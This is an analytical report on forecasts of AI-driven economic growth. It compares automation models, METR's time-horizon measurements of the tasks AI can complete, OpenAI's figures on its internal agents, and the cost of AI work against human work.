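The results depend heavily on the share of tasks automated, which no statistical agency records. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By these estimates, the automated share in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improved falls from 3.6 points to 0.1 in private business. In software it falls below zero, so the calculation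 no longer shows that machines improved faster than people. The finding that machines improved at least 3 points faster therefore depends on the accuracy of ChatGPT's estimates, and on the assumption that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard.

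Jones and Tonetti add research to the model to make their projections. Automation raises output, which funds more research. That research improves machines, which leads to more automation. The projections then depend on how fast machines improve.

| | AI continues the past pattern | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between machines and people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
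| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | growth explodes, but only after 2100 | infinite income before 2060 |

In the first column, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions about the hardest tasks: people always keep 3% of tasks, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or machines take over every task by some date. The three paths look the same for 75 years and then diverge completely, for the same reason that the power-law and bounded distributions are hard to tell apart early on.

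They also calculate how much output would rise if machines did some tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changed. If s is those tasks' share of the economy, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, and unlimited software would raise output by about 1% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3. If cognitive labour makes up a third of the economy, unlimited cognitive labour would raise output by about 18%.

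### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use similar equations but reach a very different conclusion. They define explosive growth as world output exceeding its previous peak by at least 30% in a single year. They give about even odds that widespread automation followed by explosive growth will happen this century, and offer three arguments for it.

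Erdil and Besiroglu first argue that AI would turn labour into something people can produce by investing. In standard growth models, doubling both workers and machines roughly doubles output, and better ideas raise it further. Today the number of workers does not rise when output does. If AI can do the work, people can invest the extra output in more AI workers and more research, which raise output again, and growth keeps accelerating. Using an estimate by Bloom and colleagues of how quickly ideas get harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would accelerate even if doubling all physical inputs raised output by only about 60%.

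In the second argument, cheap digital workers are enough to speed up growth, even without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu put the brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²² a year. A dollar bought about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a year in 2023, so a digital worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, investing a fifth of output is enough for growth of 30% a year. If the brain does ten times as many operations, a digital worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast. If performance per dollar improved by 49% a year, it would rise tenfold in about six years, bringing the higher figure down to $15,000.

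The third argument allows for weak links, which are tasks that limit total output. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output rises 100-fold if machines do 90% of tasks in unlimited amounts and people do the rest. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a 2.7-fold rise for the same 90%, and two assumptions account for the difference.

| Elasticity between tasks | Workers stay where they are | All inputs move to the remaining tasks |
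|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 2.7× | 27× |
| 0.5 (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 10× | 100× |
| 0.61 (*GATE* default) | 35× | 345× |

Jones and Tonetti have the better argument on elasticity. Most estimates measure how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Firms can do this partly by automating more tasks, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves must be lower. Erdil and Besiroglu wrote that an elasticity below about a third would prevent such enormous gains but doubted that a value that low was realistic. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They also point out that computers' share of income in private business fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as the amount of computing grew rapidly. An elasticity below one would produce that pattern, though their data predate most of the recent spending on AI chips.

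Each calculation makes an extreme assumption about how workers move between tasks. If AI did all office work, the former office workers would eventually find other work, whereas the static formula implies that they would stay idle forever. But they could not all become electricians and nurses at once, and faster automation would give them less time to retrain. A very fast transition would therefore raise output less at first than the right-hand column suggests.

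Even a huge increase in output counts as explosive growth only if it happens quickly. At 30% a year, output takes 17.5 years to rise 100-fold and 3.8 years to rise 2.7-fold, so a slower transition would not qualify. There could also be too little computing hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers. They also consider shortages of land and energy, as well as regulation, which they think is unlikely to prevent explosive growth because the incentives to use AI would be so strong.

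The two sides disagree most about the speed of automation. Workers move freely in Jones and Tonetti's long-run projections, as they do in Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument. Growth still accelerates slowly in those projections because machines at first take over only about 2% to 4% of the remaining tasks each year. At 4%, the share of tasks left to humans takes 17 years to halve. In Davidson's result, AI becomes able to do the last 80% of work in three years. If he is right, the weak links disappear before they can hold growth back for long. The weak-link argument can't settle whether it is better to base the rate of automation on the past, when machines needed a separate invention for almost every task, as Jones and Tonetti do, or on how fast effective compute might grow, as Davidson does.

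### Whether one number can rank all tasks

The models of Korinek and Suh, Davidson and Epoch AI all assume that a single quantity, computing, determines the order in which machines take over tasks. Better algorithms fit this assumption if they reduce every task's computing requirement by the same factor, because machines then take over tasks in the same order, only faster. But progress is uneven across tasks. Better programming cut the computing needed for grandmaster-level chess at least 30,000-fold, and nobody has suggested a similar reduction for folding laundry. Epoch AI acknowledges that effective compute does not distinguish between methods that reduce the computing needed for an existing ability and methods that make a new ability possible.

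With a power-law distribution, the unautomated share should shrink faster when computing improves faster. Jones and Tonetti's series on past automation allows a rough test of this. Computing performance per dollar grew about 66% a year between 1975 and 2000, according to Nordhaus's figures. For general-purpose processors, Coyle and Hampton's figures give about 23% a year between 2000 and 2022. With a constant exponent, the yearly fall in the unautomated share should therefore have slowed from 1.9% to about 0.8%, but in ChatGPT's estimates it slowed only to 1.7%.

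This is weak evidence against the assumption, because ChatGPT may have smoothed the history and much of the automation involved tractors and conveyor belts rather than computers. But it means nobody can use this record to estimate the exponent for AI.

Software provides a more recent test of *GATE*. If effective compute has grown 14.7-fold a year since the start of 2025, the largest training run reached about 10²⁸ effective operations by December 2026. In *GATE*, AI starts to take over new tasks at 10^30.5, about 300 times as much, yet AI can already complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day. *GATE* lets developers use extra computing at run time in place of training, but even the maximum, 100,000 times as much per task, would only just reach the threshold. The default threshold is therefore too high for software work, unless that work was part of the 10% of tasks that *GATE*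 counts as automated from the start.

Lowering the threshold for all tasks would not solve the problem, because robots still can't do a plumber's work. Automation probably reached software early because there is plenty of code to train on and code is easy to check, not because the work needs little computing. Epoch AI notes that its model does not account for data, which could be especially expensive for tasks that involve physical experience.

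A forecast based on one number can fail without warning if automation has a second requirement. Suppose that 60% of tasks need only computing, while the other 40% also need recordings of physical work, which nobody has made yet. If machines take over ten percentage points of tasks a year, a forecaster who starts at 10% and watches for five years will see a straight line and predict full automation four years later. But automation will stop at 60%, however cheap computing becomes, until someone collects the data. With σ at 0.3 and unlimited machine work on the automated tasks, output would level off at 1.5 times its original level if workers stayed in their original tasks, or 3.7 times if they all moved to the remaining tasks.

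## The length of tasks AI can complete

METR directly measures the tasks AI models can complete, so forecasters who use its results do not need to estimate ability from computing power. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Many forecasters now extrapolate the trend in this horizon instead of the trend in chip prices.

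### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, then write a program that does it. Seven machine learning research problems take eight hours each. Software scores all the tasks.

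The researchers then timed professionals with an average of about five years' experience, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

Next, each model tried each task about eight times, and the researchers counted a run as a success if it reached a standard set by human performance. Finally, they fitted a curve to each model's results:

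chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half.

Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon then succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks. On the same curve, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 17 seconds or less. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more short tasks, and small flaws in the tasks would distort the result.

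The horizon describes how hard a task is, and a model usually finishes the task several times faster than a person would. A model can't reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that 1,000 separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could each solve one.

### From seven months to under four

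METR announced in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

The doubling time was already getting shorter. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

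In January 2026 METR revised its tasks, raising the total to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. The estimated length of tasks that one version of GPT-4 could complete fell 57%, while GPT-5's rose 55%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

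| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4× |
| Time horizon since 2023, January 2026 revision | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Time horizon since 2024, January 2026 revision | 89 days | 17× |
| Time horizon, November 2026 report | 3.6 months | 10× |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5.2 months | 5× |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.7 years | 1.5× |

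AI chips double in performance per dollar every 1.7 years. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 50-fold in that time. The horizon went from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months, though the two were measured on different sets of tasks. The same increase would have taken eight years if the horizon had grown only as fast as performance per dollar.

Moore's law is a poor guide to when models will complete longer tasks. Suppose the length of tasks models can complete depends only on effective compute, and hardware supplies an eighth of the growth in effective compute. If budgets stopped growing and algorithms stopped improving, that length would take eight times as long to double, or about 2.4 years.

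*METR Time Horizons* expects the present pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. Developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total budgets while that share was small, but once it is large, this spending can grow only about as fast as the budgets do.

### What the number leaves out

METR's contractors start each task without prior context, as a new employee or a freelancer would. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues used tasks from METR's own software and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models succeeded as often as expected for tasks of the length the contractors took, but less often than expected for tasks of the length the maintainers took. If the same ratio holds for longer tasks, a task that takes a contractor 27 hours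 would take an experienced employee 1.5 to 5.4 hours.

METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a field whose horizon is 100 times shorter than software's would be two years behind, provided it improves at the same rate. It may not, since Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

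Automatic scoring makes the tasks tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the tasks are so contrived that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He draws on METR's own list of differences between the tasks and real work. For instance, none of the original tasks involves dealing with other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource.

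Witkin overstates this objection, because Kwa and colleagues tested part of it. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. The objection is therefore stronger against their estimates of how long a task models can complete than against their estimate of how fast that length is growing.

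The effect on the level can be very large. METR's *Notes* describes a study of code changes by recent AI agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers of the software would have rejected about half of them. If half of all passing work were unusable at every task length, no model could exceed 50% on the stricter standard, and its 50% horizon would be zero. (Maintainers also turn down some code written by people, so the comparison is a little unfair to AI.)

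Models are weaker still at work that depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI in its November tests, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

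Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar for a technology whose main problem is reliability. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%. But GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that learns which tasks belong to the first third can rely on the model for those. People were not very reliable either, succeeding in only 286 of 558 attempts at METR's longer tasks.

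### Errors near the top of the range

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. By early 2026 the best models were succeeding at nearly every task in the set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, equal to 13 months of progress at the latest rate. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

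The human times for long tasks are also poorly supported. In the January revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. The leading models' scores also depended on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 in the range of one to four hours, where those models stood in 2025. The topics were public, so a developer could improve its score by training on similar problems, even without meaning to. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI companies have competed to beat each other's scores, which gives them a motive to train this way.

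*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans matters. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and recent models' horizons too low.

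### Agents at work inside OpenAI

Much of this uncertainty would matter less if the curve agreed with results from ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives detailed figures on the tasks that the company's own researchers give to AI agents. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Agents succeeded more often by July than in January, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

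OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* on the "jagged frontier", estimates how often agents succeeded on their own. The last two rows of the table give a rough calculation that fits METR's formula to each month's two success rates and places the typical task at 2.8 hours in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
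| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

In October, agents did better on the longer group of tasks than they had on the shorter group in March, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate in that range had more than doubled in seven months. The fitted 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, doubled in about five months. This is slower than METR's 3.6 months but far faster than any hardware trend.

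Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to serve finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

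These percentages could overstate or understate the agents' ability. Researchers probably don't give agents tasks that look hopeless, and OpenAI left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its September figures. Both choices raise the success rate. But OpenAI found that researchers gave agents longer and higher-level work as the year went on. If October's four-hour tasks were harder than March's, the agents improved more than the figures show.

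### Naam's objection

The writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google in November to argue that the best-known forecasts are badly wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI number already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. METR horizons estimated from general test scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one.

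Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. Between June and October, he says, the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's curve predicted. A constant gap would only delay a forecast, and even a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. But if AI improves more slowly on real work than on the tests, the delay gets longer every year.

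Most of the gap in level arises because METR's times come from newcomers, while OpenAI's researchers know their own projects. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's data, well within the 5- to 18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers. This explanation still supports Naam's practical point, because anyone who reads "27 hours" as three days of an experienced employee's work is overestimating AI by roughly a factor of ten.

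How fast the horizon grew depends on the success rate. In the rough calculation from OpenAI's data, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold between March and October, compared with 3.9-fold at METR's rate. The 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold, doubling every 19 months, about as slow as the improvement in chips. Agents got much better at hard tasks but still failed at a fair number of easy ones. The 80% figures are less reliable than the 50% figures because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. But they agree in direction with Naam's, and an employer who wants to leave agents unsupervised needs the higher success rate.

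### Compared with a hardware curve

The time-horizon curve has a much shorter record than Moore's law, and METR has changed the tasks twice in 20 months. The curve has risen faster since 2024, but less than three years of data is too little to support a confident forecast of the next ten years.

An early forecast based on the trend did well. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. She extended the trend and added a little for the recent acceleration. In March she thought the forecast was much too conservative, but METR's figure in November was 27 hours, although the new tasks make the match less exact than it looks.

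Extending the different measures to a month of work, or 167 hours, shows how much depends on the choice between them.

| Measure | Horizon now | Doubling time | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | 27 hours | 3.6 months | September 2027 |
| METR's tasks, 80% success, if five times shorter | 5.4 hours | 3.6 months | mid-2028 |
| OpenAI's tasks, 50% success | 2.2 hours | 5 months | mid-2029 |
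| OpenAI's tasks, 80% success | 16 minutes | 19 months | about 2041 |

The first three dates are less than two years apart, while a hardware forecast shifts by 40 to 70 years depending on which estimate of the brain's computing power it uses. The time-horizon curve therefore deserves more trust than any curve of chip prices when forecasting software work that someone can check over the next year or two. The last date rests on a few months of data from one company, and more data could easily change it. For now, though, reliable, unsupervised work may be improving far more slowly than the headline number.

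The curve will also become harder to update. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. For month-long tasks, the same work would take over 16,000 hours. Once tasks take a person 3.6 months of full-time work, the horizon could double before METR finishes timing the first task.

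## When AI work costs less than human work

An employer who could give a task to an AI model also has to consider the total cost of completing it. Cheaper computing leads to automation partly by lowering that cost, but for much office work, computing is already a very small part of the total.

### The cost of a finished task

Using AI saves money if

(m + r) / p + f + s < H

where H is the cost of having a person do the task. Running the model once costs m, and paying someone to check the result costs r. If a result is good enough with probability p, and the employer keeps trying until one is, a task takes 1/p attempts on average. The other two terms are f, the average cost of mistakes that the checker misses, and s, the cost of setting up the system divided by the number of tasks it will do.

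*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, measured most of these quantities. It collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, and other experts compared AI models' work with a professional's without knowing which was which. On 220 of the tasks, a professional needed almost seven hours on average, worth $361 at typical wages. Checking a result took 109 minutes, worth $86. GPT-5 produced a result for about 76 cents, 1/474 of the cost of the professional's time, and experts preferred its work 39% of the time.

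The table puts these figures into the formula. It also assumes that set-up costs $20,000 for 1,000 tasks, and that the checker has a 1 in 500 chance of missing a mistake that costs $10,000.

| Cost per finished task | GPT-5 | Running costs fall tenfold | Checking takes half as long | Success rate rises to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $1.95 | $0.20 | $1.95 | $0.95 |
| Checking | $220.51 | $220.51 | $110.26 | $107.50 |
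| Missed mistakes | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Set-up | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Total | $262.46 | $260.71 | $152.21 | $148.45 |

AI work already costs less than the professional's $361, but only by about a quarter. A tenfold fall in the price of computing would reduce the total cost of the AI work by less than 1%, and would take almost six years if the computing a dollar buys grows by 49% a year.

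Paying a professional cost over 5,000 times as much as running the older model GPT-4o, but experts preferred the model's work only 12.5% of the time. At that rate, checking alone costs $688 per acceptable result, nearly twice the professional's fee, so using the model would have lost money even if computing were free. Leaving aside set-up and missed mistakes, a model has to succeed at least 24% of the time to be worth using on these tasks. The threshold is the same if the professional tries the model only once and does the work by hand when the result is poor.

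Cheaper computing can still help indirectly, by making it affordable to use more. If spending ten times as much on computing for each attempt raised GPT-5's success rate from 39% to 50%, running and checking would cost $187 per finished task instead of $222. Agents now use far more computing than GPT-5 did in these tests. *AgentTime* (2026) asked three recent agents to work on tasks for set lengths of time, and at list prices they cost about $4.50, $13.50 and $18 per run. At $18 a run and $86 a check, computing is 17% of the cost of each attempt, so chip prices start to matter.

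The success rates and checking times are rough guides to ordinary work. Patwardhan and colleagues timed experts who were checking each task for the first time, and a regular user would probably get faster. They also left out the cost of reviewing people's work, though many employers do review it. But their tasks came with full instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers removed some of the context. Experts judged about 3% of its failures to be catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer.

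### The price of checking

On small tasks, even a short check can cost as much as an AI agent saves. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents running on two models cost $0.94 and $2.39. If checking costs $60 an hour, 22 minutes of it would cancel the saving from the more expensive agent. If only half of that agent's results were good enough, ten minutes of checking per attempt would cancel the saving.

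Kwa and colleagues found that the maintainers of METR's own software took 3.5 minutes on average to judge an AI-written fix. Some of the problems would have taken the maintainers only five minutes to solve themselves. At that average checking time, a model has to succeed more than 70% of the time to be worth using on a five-minute problem, although easy fixes were usually quicker to check. Outside contractors took eight minutes per fix, and their scores agreed with one another much less closely than the maintainers' scores did.

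AI might eventually do the checking too. The automatic grader that OpenAI trained for its 220 tasks agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. If employers could rely on such a grader, most of the cost of checking would become a computing cost and fall with the price of chips. But OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for experts, and an AI checker may overlook the same mistakes an AI worker makes.

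Some work is already cheap to check because a computer can run a program's tests or verify a formal proof. For such work, the cost of a finished task is mostly the cost of running the model.

### An early test with computer vision

Set-up costs can matter even more than the cost of checking. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked which visual tasks, such as inspecting products or reading medical scans, US firms would save money by automating. Earlier researchers had mostly asked which tasks AI might be able to do.

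They identified 414 such tasks in US businesses outside farming and asked people who knew the work how accurate a worker had to be. They then estimated the cost of adapting an existing vision model to reach that accuracy, running it for five years and retraining it regularly. A firm would automate a task if this total was less than what it paid workers for the time they spent on the task.

One example in the study is a bakery where five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. The study's estimate for engineering a typical system is $1.765 million, plus $242,840 a year for maintenance. Over five years, with future costs and savings discounted at 5% a year, engineering and maintenance would cost about $2.9 million and the bakery would save about $65,000. It would need about 220 bakers to break even. By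 the study's formula, the computing to run the system would cost at most $240 a year, so even free computing would make almost no difference to the decision.

Visual tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay in these businesses, and firms would have found it worthwhile to automate tasks worth 23% of that pay, or 0.4% of all pay. When Svanberg and colleagues varied their assumptions, cheaper cloud computing had little effect. Lower engineering costs, cheaper data or a lower required accuracy mattered more, but none of these raised the 23% share above 33%. With free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, the share reached 49%.

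They also simulated what would happen if the cost of the whole system fell every year from 2022. If it fell 50% a year, tasks accounting for half of the pay for visual work would be worth automating by 2026. The cost would have fallen 16-fold by then, while the share worth automating would have roughly doubled. If the cost fell 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. The whole system is unlikely to get cheaper as fast as its computing does, because data and engineering improve less predictably. As computing gets cheaper, it also makes up less of the total cost, so further falls in its price matter less.

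Sharing a system between firms made a much larger difference. If one system could do each task for the entire US economy, tasks accounting for 88% of the pay for visual work would already have been worth automating at the prices of the time. A firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of US firms, could justify automating less than a tenth of its own visual work.

General-purpose models have since made that kind of sharing common. One developer pays for the training, and millions of customers pay for what they use. If such a model can already recognise spoiled flour, the bakery needs only a camera and someone to connect it, rather than a $1.8 million engineering project. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that general models would entirely replace specialised ones, partly because they expected progress to slow, but progress in language models has sped up.

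Their other reason still holds in many workplaces. They describe a manufacturer that wanted to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. General models are unlikely to have been trained on enough pictures of those parts. For work like this, a firm still has to collect data and pay to adapt a model.

Li and colleagues, from the same research group, later estimated 11%. They used a new survey of 3,778 people who knew the work, and they assumed firms could automate part of a task. Partial automation produced most of the savings they found. Because the method changed, the new estimate is not evidence that automation became less attractive.

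### What an hour of AI work costs

As AI takes on longer tasks, it also uses more computing for each one. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked whether that cost was growing faster than the length of the tasks. He compared models by an hourly cost:

hourly cost = cost of an attempt / hours a person would need for the task

If running a model on a task costs $20 and a person would take two hours to do the same task, the model costs $10 per hour of human work replaced, however long the model takes.

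Ord used a METR chart that showed how several models' time horizons grew as spending per task rose. Both scales were logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, because doubling both the spending and the task length leaves the hourly cost unchanged. For each model, Ord drew the line with the lowest hourly cost that touched the model's curve. The point where they touch marks the model's lowest hourly cost, and beyond it, costs rise faster than task length. He called a model saturated once extending its horizon by 1% required 10% more spending.

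On the chart, a human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. At their cheapest points, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. They cost far more near their limits, where Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, or $10 and $240 per attempt. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 per attempt. Since it failed half the time, each success cost about $1,050 before any checking, compared with $180 for 1.5 hours of the engineer's time.

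Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that METR's trend came partly from spending more on each task, and that practical uses of AI would fall further and further behind it. He acknowledged that the chart covered only a few models, and that some gave their answers only at the last moment, which distorted the ends of their curves. He also noted that the prices for OpenAI's models seemed to be estimates based on an older model and could have been several times too high. He had not plotted hourly cost against release date, which would have tested his claim most directly.

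METR's own figures make AI look much cheaper. Kwa and colleagues found that over 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have earned for the same task, at $143.61 an hour. This finding is compatible with Ord's figures for individual models because it covers tasks of all lengths and excludes failed runs, while his highest costs come from tasks at the edge of a model's ability. Running costs were therefore rarely a reason to prefer a person for tasks that models could already do well.

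A later reply to Ord tested his claim about the trend and found that AI's cost relative to a person's, measured at each leading model's own horizon, had not risen from one model to the next. Capping AI spending at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth in horizons, which still doubled about every three months. The reply is better evidence about the trend than Ord's handful of curves because it follows costs across successive models. His analysis is still a useful warning against pushing one model to its limit by spending more.

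The newest AI abilities may not stay too expensive for long. If the price of o3's longest tasks fell 5- to 10-fold a year, as the price of a fixed test score has, it would drop from $350 an hour to the engineer's $120 in about six to eight months. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the longest task that AI could do for less than a person would be about a fifth to a third as long as the longest task it could do at all.

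### The budget at which people become the better buy

Some tasks have no passing score because the result can always be improved. For such tasks, an employer has to decide how much to spend on AI before switching to people. In July 2026, METR proposed measuring this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human experts would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the experts achieve more on larger ones.

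METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Since 2024, contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. Two leading contestants estimated that six of their improvements took about 140 hours and together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement, and settled on about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

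METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made the largest gain, about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. METR estimates that people would have achieved about 4% with $10,000.

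The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work, which METR considered very uncertain.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Experiments on GPUs made up about 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. Even so, METR thought cheaper chips would change these horizons little, because the agents found a few small improvements and then almost stopped finding more. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of their ideas acceptable, but described them as mostly "fiddling with knobs". Cheaper chips let the agents reach the same plateau for less money, but getting past it requires a better model.

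This was one contest, and developers have released stronger models since. METR also tested agents working alone, but people working with AI might outperform either agents or people working alone. If a future agent did better than people at every budget, there would be no budget at which to switch to people, and the expenditure horizon would no longer be finite.

### Why adoption can lag a favourable price

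Some employers already spend more on AI than on the people using it. Landymore reported in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (April 2026) that the vice president leading one Nvidia team said its computing cost far more than its employees. Engineers at Uber had already used up the company's AI budget for the year.

AI can cost less than people for the same work even when the bill is large. If a team spends another 1.5 times its payroll on AI and gets three times as much done, each piece of work costs 17% less than before. Managers can see the bill immediately but may struggle to measure the extra work. Some companies make this harder by rewarding AI use for its own sake. According to Landymore, Meta's performance reviews now depend partly on how much AI employees use.

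Savings in time also don't automatically become savings in pay. The bakery's $14,000 is the pay for 6% of five bakers' time, which adds up to less than one full job, so the owner can't save it by dismissing a baker. The owner benefits only if the bakers use the time to produce more that customers will buy, or if the bakery can cut paid hours. A large firm can combine such fractions into whole jobs, but it first has to reorganise who does what.

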